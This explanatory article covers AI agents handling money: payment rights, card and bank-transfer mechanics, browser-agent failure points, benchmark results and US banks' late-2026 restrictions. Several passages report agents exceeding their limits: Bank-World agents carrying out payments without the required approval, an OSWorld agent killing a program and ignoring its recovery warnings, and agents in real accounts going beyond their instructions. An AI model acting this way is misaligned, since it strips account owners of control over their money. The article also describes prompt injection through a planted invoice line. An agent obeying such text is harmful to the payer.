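# Letting AI agents use money: browser access to bank accounts, programmatic interfaces and spending limits

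## What an agent needs in order to use money

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal its user has set. Unlike a chatbot that explains how to pay an invoice, an agent can open the invoice, log in to the bank and pay it, if someone has given it access to the money. It may log in to a website as the account's owner would, or use a programmatic interface (API), which is a documented way for one program to send requests to another and get structured answers. The owner also has to decide what the agent may do with that access, such as view the balance, make small purchases or spend everything in the account.

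Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products on the market, applied four tests without defining the term. A product had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls without help and have write access to a computer. Five of the 30 were browser agents, which work through web pages by reading the screen or the page code, clicking and typing. Staufer and colleagues consider these riskier than chatbots with web search because a browser agent can run in the background, start when triggered and complete a transaction itself.

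### Consumer agents in 2026

In 2025 the typical shopping agent still stopped at the checkout. Visa announced that year that it would let agents pay by card within a budget the user sets. Its product chief, Jack Forestell, said agents had become good at finding things to buy but then handed the purchase back to the person, according to ABC News' *Visa wants to give artificial intelligence 'agents' your credit card*.

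Three products made letting an agent use money a practical question for ordinary people. Meta released Muse on September 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent with its own cloud computer and browser that fills out forms, books travel and shops, and that checks with the user before a purchase. It can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe that generates single-use card numbers. Instinct takes instructions over iMessage or WhatsApp, and new users need a friend's invitation or a place from the waiting list, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*. Instinct's developer, Spear Street Technology, reached a valuation of $10 billion in September 2026, according to the payments news site The Paypers (2026). OpenAI released Dots on September 29. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them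 as always-on agents inside ChatGPT. A user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Muse reached more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within a month and a half (Marketing Brew, *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption*). He said over a quarter of users shopped with it and the average purchase was more than $200. In a small independent trial in November, Reuters reporters gave Muse $200 to spend on gifts for five fictional relatives (*Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?*, 2026). It suggested gifts, waited for approval and bought five items within the budget. It also got stuck 11 times while trying to complete a purchase, sometimes because of retailers' defences against bots.

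An agent can't do much of this work without access to money, so the products request broad access to users' accounts and data. The Week's *Muse* reports that the app requests access to the user's email account and calendar and, for full use, also to the address book, bank account and credit card.

### Four payment rights

Payment rights are what an agent can do with money. The four rights, from least to most dangerous, are to read, propose a payment, pay within limits, and change the limits.

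An agent with read-only access can see balances and transactions but cannot move money. Finances, a ChatGPT feature, needs only this access. US users connect their bank accounts, and OpenAI promises answers about their spending, savings and investments. Banks object least to read-only access. The Paypers reports that JPMorgan Chase, which stops outside agents from paying, still supports data sharing through open banking, which gives third parties customer-approved access to bank accounts through APIs without sharing the password. Read-only access still carries risk, because a list of transactions shows whom a business pays, how much and on what day, and a fraudster could use that to forge a convincing invoice.

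An agent with the right to propose payments fills in the payee, amount and date, and a person then approves or refuses the payment. According to Meta's statements in Mint's *OpenAI Dots vs Meta Muse*, Muse for Small Business, a version that links to Stripe and the accounting program QuickBooks, needs approval before it publishes, sends or spends. This protection depends on the person checking each request carefully and on the product stopping for approval every time. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* found that Muse's default permission setting prompted the user for only some actions.

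An agent that can pay within limits doesn't need approval for each purchase. A spending limit is a cap on the amount or number of payments that the issuer, bank or wallet enforces, rather than the agent. If a user merely tells an agent to spend no more than $200, the agent may misread the instruction or lose track of it. If the card issuer declines every purchase that would take the month's total past $200, the cap holds even when the agent makes a mistake. The most the agent can spend before anyone notices a problem is the cap multiplied by the number of periods that pass, so a $200 monthly cap allows up to $600 over three months.

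The right to change the limits includes raising a cap, adding a payee, issuing another card, switching off alerts and replacing the phone number that receives security codes. Each of these loosens a control that the owner was relying on. An agent with this right can raise the cap before it spends, so the most the owner could lose rises to the whole balance, plus any overdraft or credit line.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, includes a comparable scale of autonomy. At Level 0 the agent only advises. At Level 1 it proposes payments and carries out pre-approved kinds within strict limits, while people handle exceptions. At Level 2 it makes many kinds of transactions under a policy, and people review them periodically. At Level 3 people set only goals and constraints. Mao and colleagues reserve the term "autonomous financial agent"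 for software that pays without approval for each transaction, which would exclude Muse as Meta describes it.

Their scale measures how much a person supervises the agent, while payment rights describe what the account's own systems will allow. An agent under close supervision may still hold a password that gives full access to the account. The scale has no level for changing the limits, because people set the constraints even at Level 3.

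### Passwords, tokens and planted text

How finely an owner can divide these rights depends on what she hands over. Credential sharing means giving an agent or company the customer's own username and password so that it can log in as the customer. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* describes users of personal agents already handing over email logins and credit card details. On most banking sites, a password that lets an agent read a balance also lets it make payments and change at least some of the limits. Meta keeps passwords in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. This makes a leak less likely, but it doesn't restrict what the agent can do once it has logged in.

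Multi-factor authentication somewhat limits what an agent can do with a password, because logging in or making a payment also requires a second proof, such as a code or a fingerprint. An agent without the owner's phone has to stop and ask for the code. If the code arrives by text message or email and the agent can read those too, the second proof adds little protection.

An access token is a digital key that lets a program do certain things in an account. Its scope is the list of actions it permits, such as only reading balances. If an agent with a read-only token sends a payment request, the bank's server rejects it, regardless of why the agent sent it. The account owner can cancel the token without changing her password.

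Such outside checks matter because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something an agent reads, such as a web page or email, to make it follow the attacker's instructions. For example, an invoice might include a line in tiny type that gives a different bank account for the payment. The language model processes the user's request and the invoice as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to separate the user's instructions from the attacker's. An attacker who succeeds can use whatever payment rights the agent has.

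### How a card payment works

In a card purchase, the cardholder buys from the merchant. The issuer is the bank or card company that provides the card and pays on the cardholder's behalf. The acquirer is the merchant's bank, which collects the money for it. A network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the issuer and the acquirer and sets the rules.

Suppose an agent pays $49 for software. The merchant sends the card number and the amount through its acquirer to the network, which passes them on to the issuer. The issuer checks whether the card is active, whether the account has enough money or credit, whether the purchase looks fraudulent and whether it breaks any limit on the card. It then approves or declines the purchase, usually within a few seconds, a step called card authorization. If it approves, the issuer sets $49 aside but doesn't move any money until settlement,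 usually within one to three business days, when the merchant submits the final amount and the issuer pays the acquirer through the network.

A spending limit normally applies at authorization, when the issuer can still refuse the payment. The merchant can cancel the sale and release the money until the payment settles. The final amount can also differ from the authorized amount, for example when a restaurant adds a tip or a shop sends only half the order. To get money back after settlement, the cardholder needs either a refund from the merchant or a chargeback, a dispute in which the issuer takes the money back from the merchant's side under the network's rules.

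Other ways of paying make mistakes harder to undo. Ordinary bank transfers in the United States run over ACH, a network that handles payments in batches. Wires are transfers that banks send one at a time, often for large sums. Instant payments run over newer systems such as RTP and FedNow. A stablecoin is a blockchain token whose issuer aims to keep its value equal to a unit of currency, usually one dollar. The table gives typical US figures.

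| Payment type | Speed | How far a payment can be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Approval in seconds; settlement in one to three business days | Widely: the merchant can cancel or refund, and the cardholder can dispute the charge, often for months |
| Bank transfer (ACH) | Same day to three business days | Partly: the sender's side can try to reverse a clear error, such as a duplicate or a wrong amount, within five banking days |
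| Wire | Minutes to hours on a business day | Rarely: after acceptance, recovery usually depends on the recipient's cooperation |
| Instant payment | Seconds, at any hour | Rarely: the payment is final at once, and the sender's bank can only request a return |
| Stablecoin transfer | Seconds to minutes, at any hour | Almost never: the recipient has to send the money back |

The fastest payments are mostly irreversible, which is a problem when software can send many of them before anyone checks. A mistaken $200 card purchase may take an afternoon of emails to undo, but $200 sent by mistake in stablecoins probably can't be recovered. Mao and colleagues list irreversibility among the properties of finance that research on language-model security often overlooks.

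### A design studio and its four jobs

A hypothetical four-person design studio has $20,000 in its account. The owner wants an agent to read the balances, renew a $49 monthly software subscription, buy up to $200 of supplies a month from three shops, and pay one $3,800 supplier invoice.

To read the balances, the agent needs only read access. To pay for the subscription, it needs permission to pay within limits, which can be as tight as one $49 payment a month to one merchant. If the price rises to $59, the payment should fail and a person should review it. Many software companies keep the card on file and charge it automatically every month, in which case the agent only has to check the amount.

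To buy supplies, the agent also needs the right to pay within limits, but with more discretion. It has to choose the items and the shop, and approving every box of pens would take the studio more time than the agent saves. A cap of $200 a month and a list of three permitted merchants would be suitable. Including the subscription, the agent could then spend up to $249 a month, a little over 1 percent of the money in the account.

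The invoice is 19 percent of the money in the account and larger than a year of subscription and supplies, which comes to $2,988. The supplier may well want a bank transfer or a wire, and either is harder to get back than a card payment. A cap on the amount doesn't help much, because one high enough for the real invoice would also allow a $3,800 payment to a forged account number. A list of permitted payees would help more, but someone would first have to change the limits by adding the new supplier to the list.

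For this job, the agent should have only the right to propose payments. It reads the invoice and fills in the payment. Before releasing the money, one of the four people calls the supplier, on a number the studio already had, to check the account number. No job on the list needs the right to change the limits, so only the owner keeps that right. She sets the caps, issues the cards and adds the supplier as a payee.

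## How an agent operates a bank account through a browser, and where it fails

Suppose the studio's owner gives a browser agent her bank password and tells it to pay the $3,800 invoice from start to finish. The agent works in a loop. It captures the page as a screenshot, as code or as both. The language model then chooses an action, such as clicking a spot or typing into a field, the browser carries it out, and the agent captures the page again. It sees nothing that happens between captures. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer-use agents by the research group XLANG Lab, the software paused for three seconds after every action, in addition to the model's thinking time. The agent may therefore miss things a person would notice, such as a message that appears for a second or a button that moves as the page loads.

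### Logging in

The agent first has to reach the bank's real website. If it searches for the bank by name and follows an advertisement to a fake login page, it will send the password to a thief. The fake page can look exactly like the real one. Giving the agent the bank's exact web address avoids this.

On the real site, the agent enters the username and password while the bank's fraud software assesses the login. Device checks look for a cookie from an earlier login and compare details such as the browser version, time zone and screen size with those of browsers the customer has used before. The network address gives a rough location and often reveals whether the connection comes from a home or a data centre. Bot detection examines behaviour, such as typing rhythm, mouse movements and how quickly the user moves between pages. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on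 live websites and found that they typed unnaturally and lacked normal mouse movements. Muse's cloud computer would also look like an unfamiliar device.

None of these signals is proof, because a customer using a new laptop in a hotel looks unusual too. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports a survey in which 52 percent of banks could not tell good agent traffic from bad, although Darwinium, the company behind the survey, sells fraud prevention. A suspicious login may lead to an extra security question, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, or a locked account. A lockout is the most disruptive because the owner also loses access until she resolves it with the bank. Some banks have policies against agents. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cites an industry source who told Reuters that banks typically detect and block transactions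 by agents using customers' passwords.

The agent next has to get through multi-factor authentication. If the bank texts a code to the owner's phone, the agent has to recognise the request, ask her for the code and enter it before it expires, often within a few minutes. If she replies late, the agent may request a new code, which usually cancels the old one, and then enter the old one when she sends it. If the bank wants a fingerprint or a tap in its phone app, the agent has to wait for her and notice when the page changes. These failures are easy to see and fairly harmless, since the agent is still outside the account.

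Banks also end a session after several minutes without activity. An agent can easily be idle for that long while it waits for a person or works through a long invoice. When the session has expired, the browser shows a login page instead of the account. If this happens before the agent confirms a payment, the only harm is a delay.

### Filling in the payment form

Inside the account, the agent has to find the payment form, perhaps after closing a pop-up about paperless statements or a new loan. Even closing a pop-up can be hard. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a pop-up on a travel-booking site kept moving around the screen. The agent located the close button correctly, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. On a bank's page, a late click like that could land on another link or button.

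In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such disturbances affect agents' performance. They built ten websites, gave agents 149 tasks on clean pages, then repeated the tasks with one kind of disturbance at a time. All eight models did worse under every disturbance. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, passed 61.4 percent of the checkpoints on clean pages. Its score fell to 54.8 percent when text sizes and positions changed, 50.3 percent with pop-ups, and 33.7 percent when some buttons needed a double click with no notice on the page. Human testers passed every checkpoint under every condition. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

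The bank's menu may offer bill payments, transfers, wires and instant payments. An agent that picks the wrong type can still pay the supplier, so nothing looks wrong, but the owner may be unable to reverse the payment if it contains a mistake.

The studio has never paid this supplier, so the agent also has to add it as a payee. The owner had meant to keep that right for herself, but her password lets the agent do it. The agent copies two numbers from the invoice: the routing number, which identifies the supplier's bank, and the account number. A routing number includes a check digit that catches most typing errors. US account numbers have no common check digit, so if the agent reads an 8 as a 3 in a blurry scan, the form may well accept the wrong number. The form may also accept a fraudster's account number from a fake invoice or prompt injection. In either case, the first sign of trouble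 may be the supplier asking about the missing payment.

Some amount fields fill in from the right, so typing 3800 produces $38.00, and some forms clear a field when the agent goes back to correct the date. An agent can catch these errors by rereading the form after typing, but agents often skip this check. One *OSWorld 2.0* task was to file an expense claim, which involved matching receipts to charges on a replica bank site. The agent read the rules, checked the charges and submitted the claim, but the claim could still contain incorrect fields or lack supporting documents.

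The last page before payment shows the payee, amount and date, with a button to confirm. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, six of the eight models had many failed runs that reached the final confirmation but didn't complete it. If this happened to the studio, the form would be filled in but the invoice would remain unpaid, and no money would be lost.

If the agent clicks, the bank may ask for another code because the payee is new. The bank should then display a confirmation with a reference number. The agent has to read this page carefully, because "submitted", "scheduled" and "under review" mean different things. It then has to check that the payment appears in the account's records with the right payee and amount.

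### When the agent can't tell whether it paid

Sometimes no confirmation appears because the page hangs after the click, or because the session expires and the login page comes up. The agent can't tell from the screen whether the request never reached the bank, leaving the supplier unpaid, or the bank accepted the payment and only the confirmation failed to arrive.

If the agent tries again, it pays the invoice once if the first request never arrived, but twice if it did, so that $7,600 leaves the account instead of $3,800. If it waits, the worst outcome is a late payment. An unclear result is the worst failure in the sequence because the agent may have done everything right until then, and trying again, the natural next step, causes the loss. Trying again is usually safe after an outright refusal.

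The agent should stop and look for the payment in the account's records. However, a bank transfer may take hours to appear, and scheduled payments are often listed on a different page from completed ones, so an agent that checks too soon or on the wrong page could wrongly conclude that the payment failed. If the records don't show whether the payment went through, someone should call the bank before anyone pays again.

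The studio can try to reverse a duplicate bank transfer, but if it was a wire or an instant payment, the studio would depend on the supplier to send the money back. An honest supplier would probably return it or credit it against the next invoice, but until then the studio would be without the extra $3,800.

Payment APIs can prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique label that makes the server carry out a request only once, even if it arrives several times. An agent using a bank's web page usually can't attach one. Some sites disable the button after one click or warn about a second payment of the same amount, but an agent may ignore the warning. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent repeatedly killed an office program and ignored its document recovery warnings to get on with the task.

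Agents tend to repeat an action when nothing seems to happen. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs recorded as failures on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing agents. They judged that the agent had actually failed in 122 of the runs. In 36 of these (29.5 percent), the main problem was that the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page kept showing no results.

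Those clicks were harmless because they changed nothing. But if an agent keeps clicking a payment button that works but appears broken, it could send several payments. There is no good figure for how often this happens on bank sites. The ClawBench tests can't be used to measure it because their software blocks the final request before it reaches the website, so the agent never has to deal with what happens next.

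### How small error rates add up

Paying an invoice takes about 12 steps: open the bank's site, enter the password, supply the code, close any pop-ups, find the form, choose the account to pay from, add the payee, enter the amount, set the date, review the details, confirm, and check the result. If the agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time, it completes about 78 percent of payments (0.98¹²), and a business that makes 20 payments a month would have about four failures. At 99.5 percent per step, the agent completes about 94 percent of payments, and the business has about one failure a month. Reducing that to one failure a year would require about 99.97 percent per step.

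The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one step doesn't change the odds at another. Real errors often share a cause. An unfamiliar page layout, for example, may cause errors at several steps of the same payment. The errors are then concentrated in fewer payments, and more of the others succeed. If each step still succeeds 98 percent of the time, the success rate for whole payments could range from 76 percent, if no payment contains more than one error, to 98 percent, if the errors always occur together. The business would have between 0.4 and 4.8 failures a month.

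Whole tasks show this kind of clustering too. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks, with eight attempts per task. On the 25 tasks that the agent had to complete from a single set of instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 55 percent of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the model would pass all eight attempts on fewer than 1 percent of tasks. It did so on 8 of the 25, and failed all eight attempts on 5 others. An agent may therefore be reliable on one kind of payment and fail consistently on another, so its average success rate is a poor guide to how it will perform on either.

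The total also counts a failed login the same as a double payment, though a failed login wastes only a few minutes. The owner should worry more about the number of silent or unclear failures than about the total.

### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks score agents on full completion and on partial progress. On *OSWorld 2.0*, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, an agent fully completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. The table gives the best results from the original studies. A dash means that the main results don't include that type of score.

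| Benchmark | Where the agent works | Best full completion | Best partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld 2.0*, June 2026 | Desktop programs and replica websites | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 54.8% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| ClawBench, Zhang and colleagues | 144 live websites | 33.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | – |
| StressWeb, Bai and colleagues, clean pages | Ten purpose-built websites | – | 61.4% (o4-mini) |
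| Bank-World, Rupawalla, single instructions | Simulated banks, through software tools | 55.0% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 63.8% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |

Giving an agent partial credit for the steps it completes is a poor way to judge whether it can make payments. An agent that logs in, finds the form and enters the right amount, but gets one digit of the account number wrong, has done most of the task and may have sent $3,800 to a stranger.

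The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and some change while the agent is working, for instance when a new email arrives. Agents lost track of instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. They rarely failed because they lacked basic skill with the mouse and keyboard. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

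Newer models have much higher partial scores. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, which includes the company's own agent, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 percent. There are fewer new figures for full completion. Steel.dev, a third-party leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 5 at 31.43 percent, from an independent run by Snorkel. The gain since June is hard to measure exactly because several of the recent partial scores come from the models' developers and cover only an offline subset of a revised version of the benchmark.

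A single payment is much shorter than most of these tasks. Tasks in the original OSWorld are closer in length, taking a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5 percent of the tasks in a verified version of that benchmark. If the steps were independent, that would correspond to a success rate of about 99.4 percent per step, close to the better of the two rates in the calculation above. Even among the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than half an hour, though, 44.4 percent were hard for agents and only 11.1 percent were easy.

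Checking only whether the final result is correct can also miss errors the agent made along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals across over 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent, compared with 83.4 percent on the original OSWorld. Mistaken clicks were among the recurring problems.

ClawBench comes closest to the conditions an agent would meet on a bank's website, because its 153 tasks run on live sites with their bot defences in place. No model solved 68 of the tasks. Failed runs often involved more activity than successful ones, partly because agents kept retrying against bot defences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 120 browser actions when it failed and 64 when it succeeded. It also cost an average of $7.51 per task, which is high for a task such as renewing a $49 subscription. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that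 failures on live sites mix what the agent couldn't do with what the site didn't allow. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is incompetent, although the payer's invoice remains unpaid either way.

Dong and colleagues found that 15.3 percent of the benchmark failures they audited were recorded wrongly, because the scoring program rejected a valid result or the task was broken. They didn't audit recorded successes, so we can't tell from this figure whether the benchmarks understate or overstate performance overall.

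None of the four benchmarks in the table has an agent log in to a real bank and send money. The bank in OSWorld 2.0 is a replica, and ClawBench leaves out tasks that require phone codes or identity checks, and real payments that its software can't safely intercept. OS-Omni, a newer benchmark from November 2026, covers phones and three desktop systems as well as the web. In *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, Ellis reports significant gaps between agents and people on long tasks.

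Bank-World includes payments and approvals but no web pages, so it helps separate problems with the browser from problems with the agent. Even with software tools in place of buttons and forms, the four models fully completed only 34 to 55 percent of attempts from single instructions. In 27 of 32 attempts at one task, they subtracted fees from a customer's refund and then charged the customer separately for the same fees. This was a calculation error rather than a retry after an unclear result, and a better interface alone wouldn't have prevented it.

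### The case for the browser

A browser agent can work on almost any site that its owner can use. Many banks, landlords and suppliers offer no API that a four-person studio could connect to, so for some jobs the only alternative to a browser agent is doing the work by hand. Using the browser also requires no new account or technical setup.

A browser agent is most useful when a person handles the riskiest steps. The studio's owner could open the bank's site, log in and pass the second check herself, then let the agent find the form and fill it in. She would compare the form with the invoice, make the usual call to the supplier, and click the final button herself, so an agent that hesitates there would not be a problem. The agent would do six of the 12 steps, from closing the pop-ups to setting the date. At 98 percent per step, it would prepare about 89 percent of forms correctly, and the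 owner would have a chance to fix the rest before any money moved. If the confirmation failed to appear, she could check the account or call the bank.

This arrangement still relies on the agent to stop for approval, because the owner's session also lets it confirm the payment. On nine Bank-World tasks that required approval, agents carried out the financial action in 255 attempts, 31 of them without approval. Grok 4.7 never acted without approval, while the other three models each did so at least eight times. Some business accounts let the owner create a second user who can prepare payments but not release them. If the bank allows an agent to log in as that user, the bank prevents it from releasing payments.

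## Why banks turn away outside agents

On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank wouldn't let just any outside agent into its systems. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said, according to ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026). The payments news site PYMNTS reported that within a week, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab had also said that outside agents couldn't move customers' money.

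### What each institution blocks and permits

| Institution | Date (2026) | What it did | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | October 13 | Confirmed that it blocks outside agents from operating retail accounts | Reading some data, such as balances, through open banking |
| Bank of America | October 14 | Said it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits | Reading balances through authorized connections |
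| Charles Schwab | October 15 | Said it blocks unauthorized agents that log in as clients | Planned connections for balances and research, without payments |
| Citigroup | October 16 | Said outside agents may not log in to accounts or make transactions there | Limited reading through certain open banking providers |
| Morgan Stanley | October 22 (press reports) | Began blocking outside agents from its platforms | No exception reported |
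| PNC | November 18 | Changed its terms to make customers responsible for their agents' actions | No block reported |
| Wells Fargo | November 24 (terms take effect) | Wrote terms that put the risk of using an agent on the customer | Agent logins, which the bank can limit or end at any time |

A JPMorgan spokeswoman told CNBC that the bank doesn't let third parties obtain customers' credentials and log in for them, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Bank of America said in a CNBC interview that it wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and that it will limit agents while it works out who is liable for their payments, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). In October, the bank also told customers not to share passwords with agents, according to TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers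 to stop sharing banking passwords*.

The evidence for Morgan Stanley's block is weaker. Unnamed sources described it to Axios, while the bank's spokesperson said only that the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms (International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*). PNC's entry is based on press reports of its new terms, including TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* and Under30CEO's *AI Financial Assistant Risks Shift to You as Banks Rewrite Terms* (2026), which gives the date. The Wells Fargo terms appear in a legal update in the National Law Review (2026).

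Most of these announcements concern consumers. JPMorgan confirmed its block for retail customers, so a business such as the design studio would have to ask whether its account has the same restrictions.

Accounts differ on how often Schwab blocks agents. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said he gets a daily report and "it's not many", according to Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*. International Business Times UK quotes him as putting the number in the "tens and twenties" each week. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* gives ten to twenty a week, and PYMNTS gives dozens. Any of these numbers is tiny for a firm with 48.6 million client accounts, the total in Charles Schwab's *Schwab Delivers Record Net New Assets & Earnings* (2026). Wurster takes the low number as a sign that few clients use agents this way. But Schwab can count only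 the agents it recognises, so the number leaves out any that got in undetected.

### Why a bank can't police a shared password

When an agent logs in with the studio owner's password, the bank treats every request in that session as hers, so the agent can make any payment she can. The bank can't set a lower limit for the agent, because limits apply to logins and the agent doesn't have its own. The bank also has no separate record of what the agent did. If $3,800 leaves the account, the log shows a payment by the owner, whether she, the agent or a thief made it.

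When an agent logs in with its owner's password, the bank may be unable to tell from its records whether a thief has the password or the agent has misread an invoice. This makes it harder to respond when something goes wrong. The bank should lock the account at once if there is a thief, but if the agent made a mistake, a lockout would only stop the owner from fixing it. The owner also can't withdraw the agent's access without changing her own password.

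A company that stores customers' bank passwords also creates a risk, because a thief who broke into it could get into many accounts at once. JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, compared agents to services that use screen scraping, which means logging in as the customer and copying data from the bank's pages. The bank has long opposed screen scraping as insecure, according to NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained*.

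A bank's fraud software may detect that a program is operating the account, but it can't necessarily tell whose program it is or whether the customer asked for it. Darwinium surveyed 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in the United States and Britain, American Banker reports. Among those at banks, 52 percent said they couldn't tell good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40 percent across industries. Only about 200 respondents worked at banks and financial technology companies, so the figure for banks rests on a still smaller group. It also reflects what managers believe about their systems, and Darwinium benefits if they believe they need better ones.

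Only 31 percent of the organisations surveyed blocked legitimate agents by default, unless they had explicitly allowed them, while 48 percent let legitimate agents in and relied on monitoring afterwards.

There is little evidence so far that outside agents have cost bank customers money. Axios reported on October 22 that banks had found agents inside customer accounts, some of which seemed to go beyond their instructions. Some agents had also contacted call centres. In many cases the customers had supplied the passwords. Gulf News notes that neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed any customer losses. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* points out that a customer's consent doesn't amount to the bank's permission. Still, using a password the customer supplied isn't the same as breaking in.

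### The money banks stand to lose

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because agents could move customers' deposits to accounts that pay more interest. US checking accounts pay about 0.1 percent on average, while some online and fintech accounts pay 3.3 to 5 percent (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). At those rates, $20,000 would earn $20 a year in the checking account and $660 to $1,000 elsewhere. Many people leave their money where it is because moving it takes effort and they need some of it for bills. An agent could compare rates every day, move the spare cash and bring it back before the rent is due.

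Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, warned in September that this could lead to an "agentic bank run". Software would withdraw customers' money to earn more interest, whereas customers in an ordinary bank run withdraw it because they fear the bank will fail. Banks would lose some of the low-interest deposits that fund their loans.

A widely quoted estimate puts the possible cost to JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo at $47 billion a year, almost half of their combined annual earnings. The three banks hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to The Paypers. Paying 3 percent on that sum would cost $48 billion, and the small difference is probably because the $1.6 trillion is rounded up.

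The estimate assumes that banks would have to pay 3 percent on every dollar, but customers need to keep some of the money available for everyday payments, so it is better read as an upper bound at that rate than as a forecast. If banks had to pay 3 percent on only a quarter of the deposits, the cost would be about $12 billion.

Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the fear "completely overdone", because customers can already move money to a better account online quickly. But Danny Lohrfink, a cofounder of the financial technology company Wealth.com, argues in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that most people would seek the best rate if they could tell an agent to do it, and that banks profit from the effort it takes now. Both accept that many customers ignore better rates, but they disagree about whether customers would still do so if software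 did the work.

There is little evidence yet to settle this. Schwab relies heavily on income from clients' low-yield cash, but The Daily Upside's *Schwab Shows No Wear from AI Agent Disruption in Robust Third quarter* reports that Morningstar's analysts found no sign of disruption in Schwab's third-quarter results. Muse had been available for only about three weeks of that quarter.

JPMorgan is testing a similar service of its own, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to maximise yield, according to The Paypers. The bank can control this tool's security but not Muse's. It can also decide which accounts the tool considers, whereas an outside agent might choose a competitor's.

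Banks have reason to ban password logins both for security and to keep deposits, so the ban alone doesn't show which matters more to them. The alternatives they offer are better evidence. An access token that let an agent pay up to $200 of bills a month would remove much of the security problem while letting very little money leave the bank. But JPMorgan has set no timetable for letting agents act directly in accounts, and Schwab's planned connections exclude moving money. This is some evidence that the banks' motive is to keep deposits, although they also have reason to wait until they know who is liable when an agent makes a mistake.

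JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, suggests that banks may eventually let outside agents in for a fee. JPMorgan raised security concerns then too, and wanted to charge for access to customer data. The dispute ended with an agreement for paid access, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*.

### What critics want instead

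David Sacks, a technology investor, argued in response to the October reports that most of the activity was customers sharing passwords with their agents, which may violate a bank's terms but isn't a cyberattack. In his statement, quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he urged banks to support agents that act at a user's direction. He cited American Express, which has an authorized connection in Muse that users can grant, limit and revoke.

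Sacks also calls read-only access a sensible interim step and says that full access with a customer's password needs more caution. He therefore largely agrees with the banks that sharing passwords is dangerous, but they differ on how quickly banks should provide a better alternative.

Theo Wasserberg, a managing director at the fintech company Embat, told ABC Money that agents need the kind of controls used in corporate banking instead of open-ended credentials. Businesses have long let other people act on their accounts, with set limits, two approvals for a payment and a record of who authorised what. The second-user login that some business accounts offer is a simple version of this.

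Agent companies could also argue that a ban without an alternative makes customers less safe. A customer who wants the work done may keep sharing her password and choose an agent that is better at passing for a person. The bank would then know even less about what was happening in her account.

### Purchases with a card number

Several banks that restrict agents in deposit accounts still accept them on credit cards. The Wall Street Journal reported on November 13 that cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi work for agents when customers enable them, in an article Mint republished as *AI bots are using credit cards*. JPMorgan, the largest US credit card issuer by purchase volume, has been blocking agents that shop with a card number a customer has given them, according to the Journal's unnamed sources.

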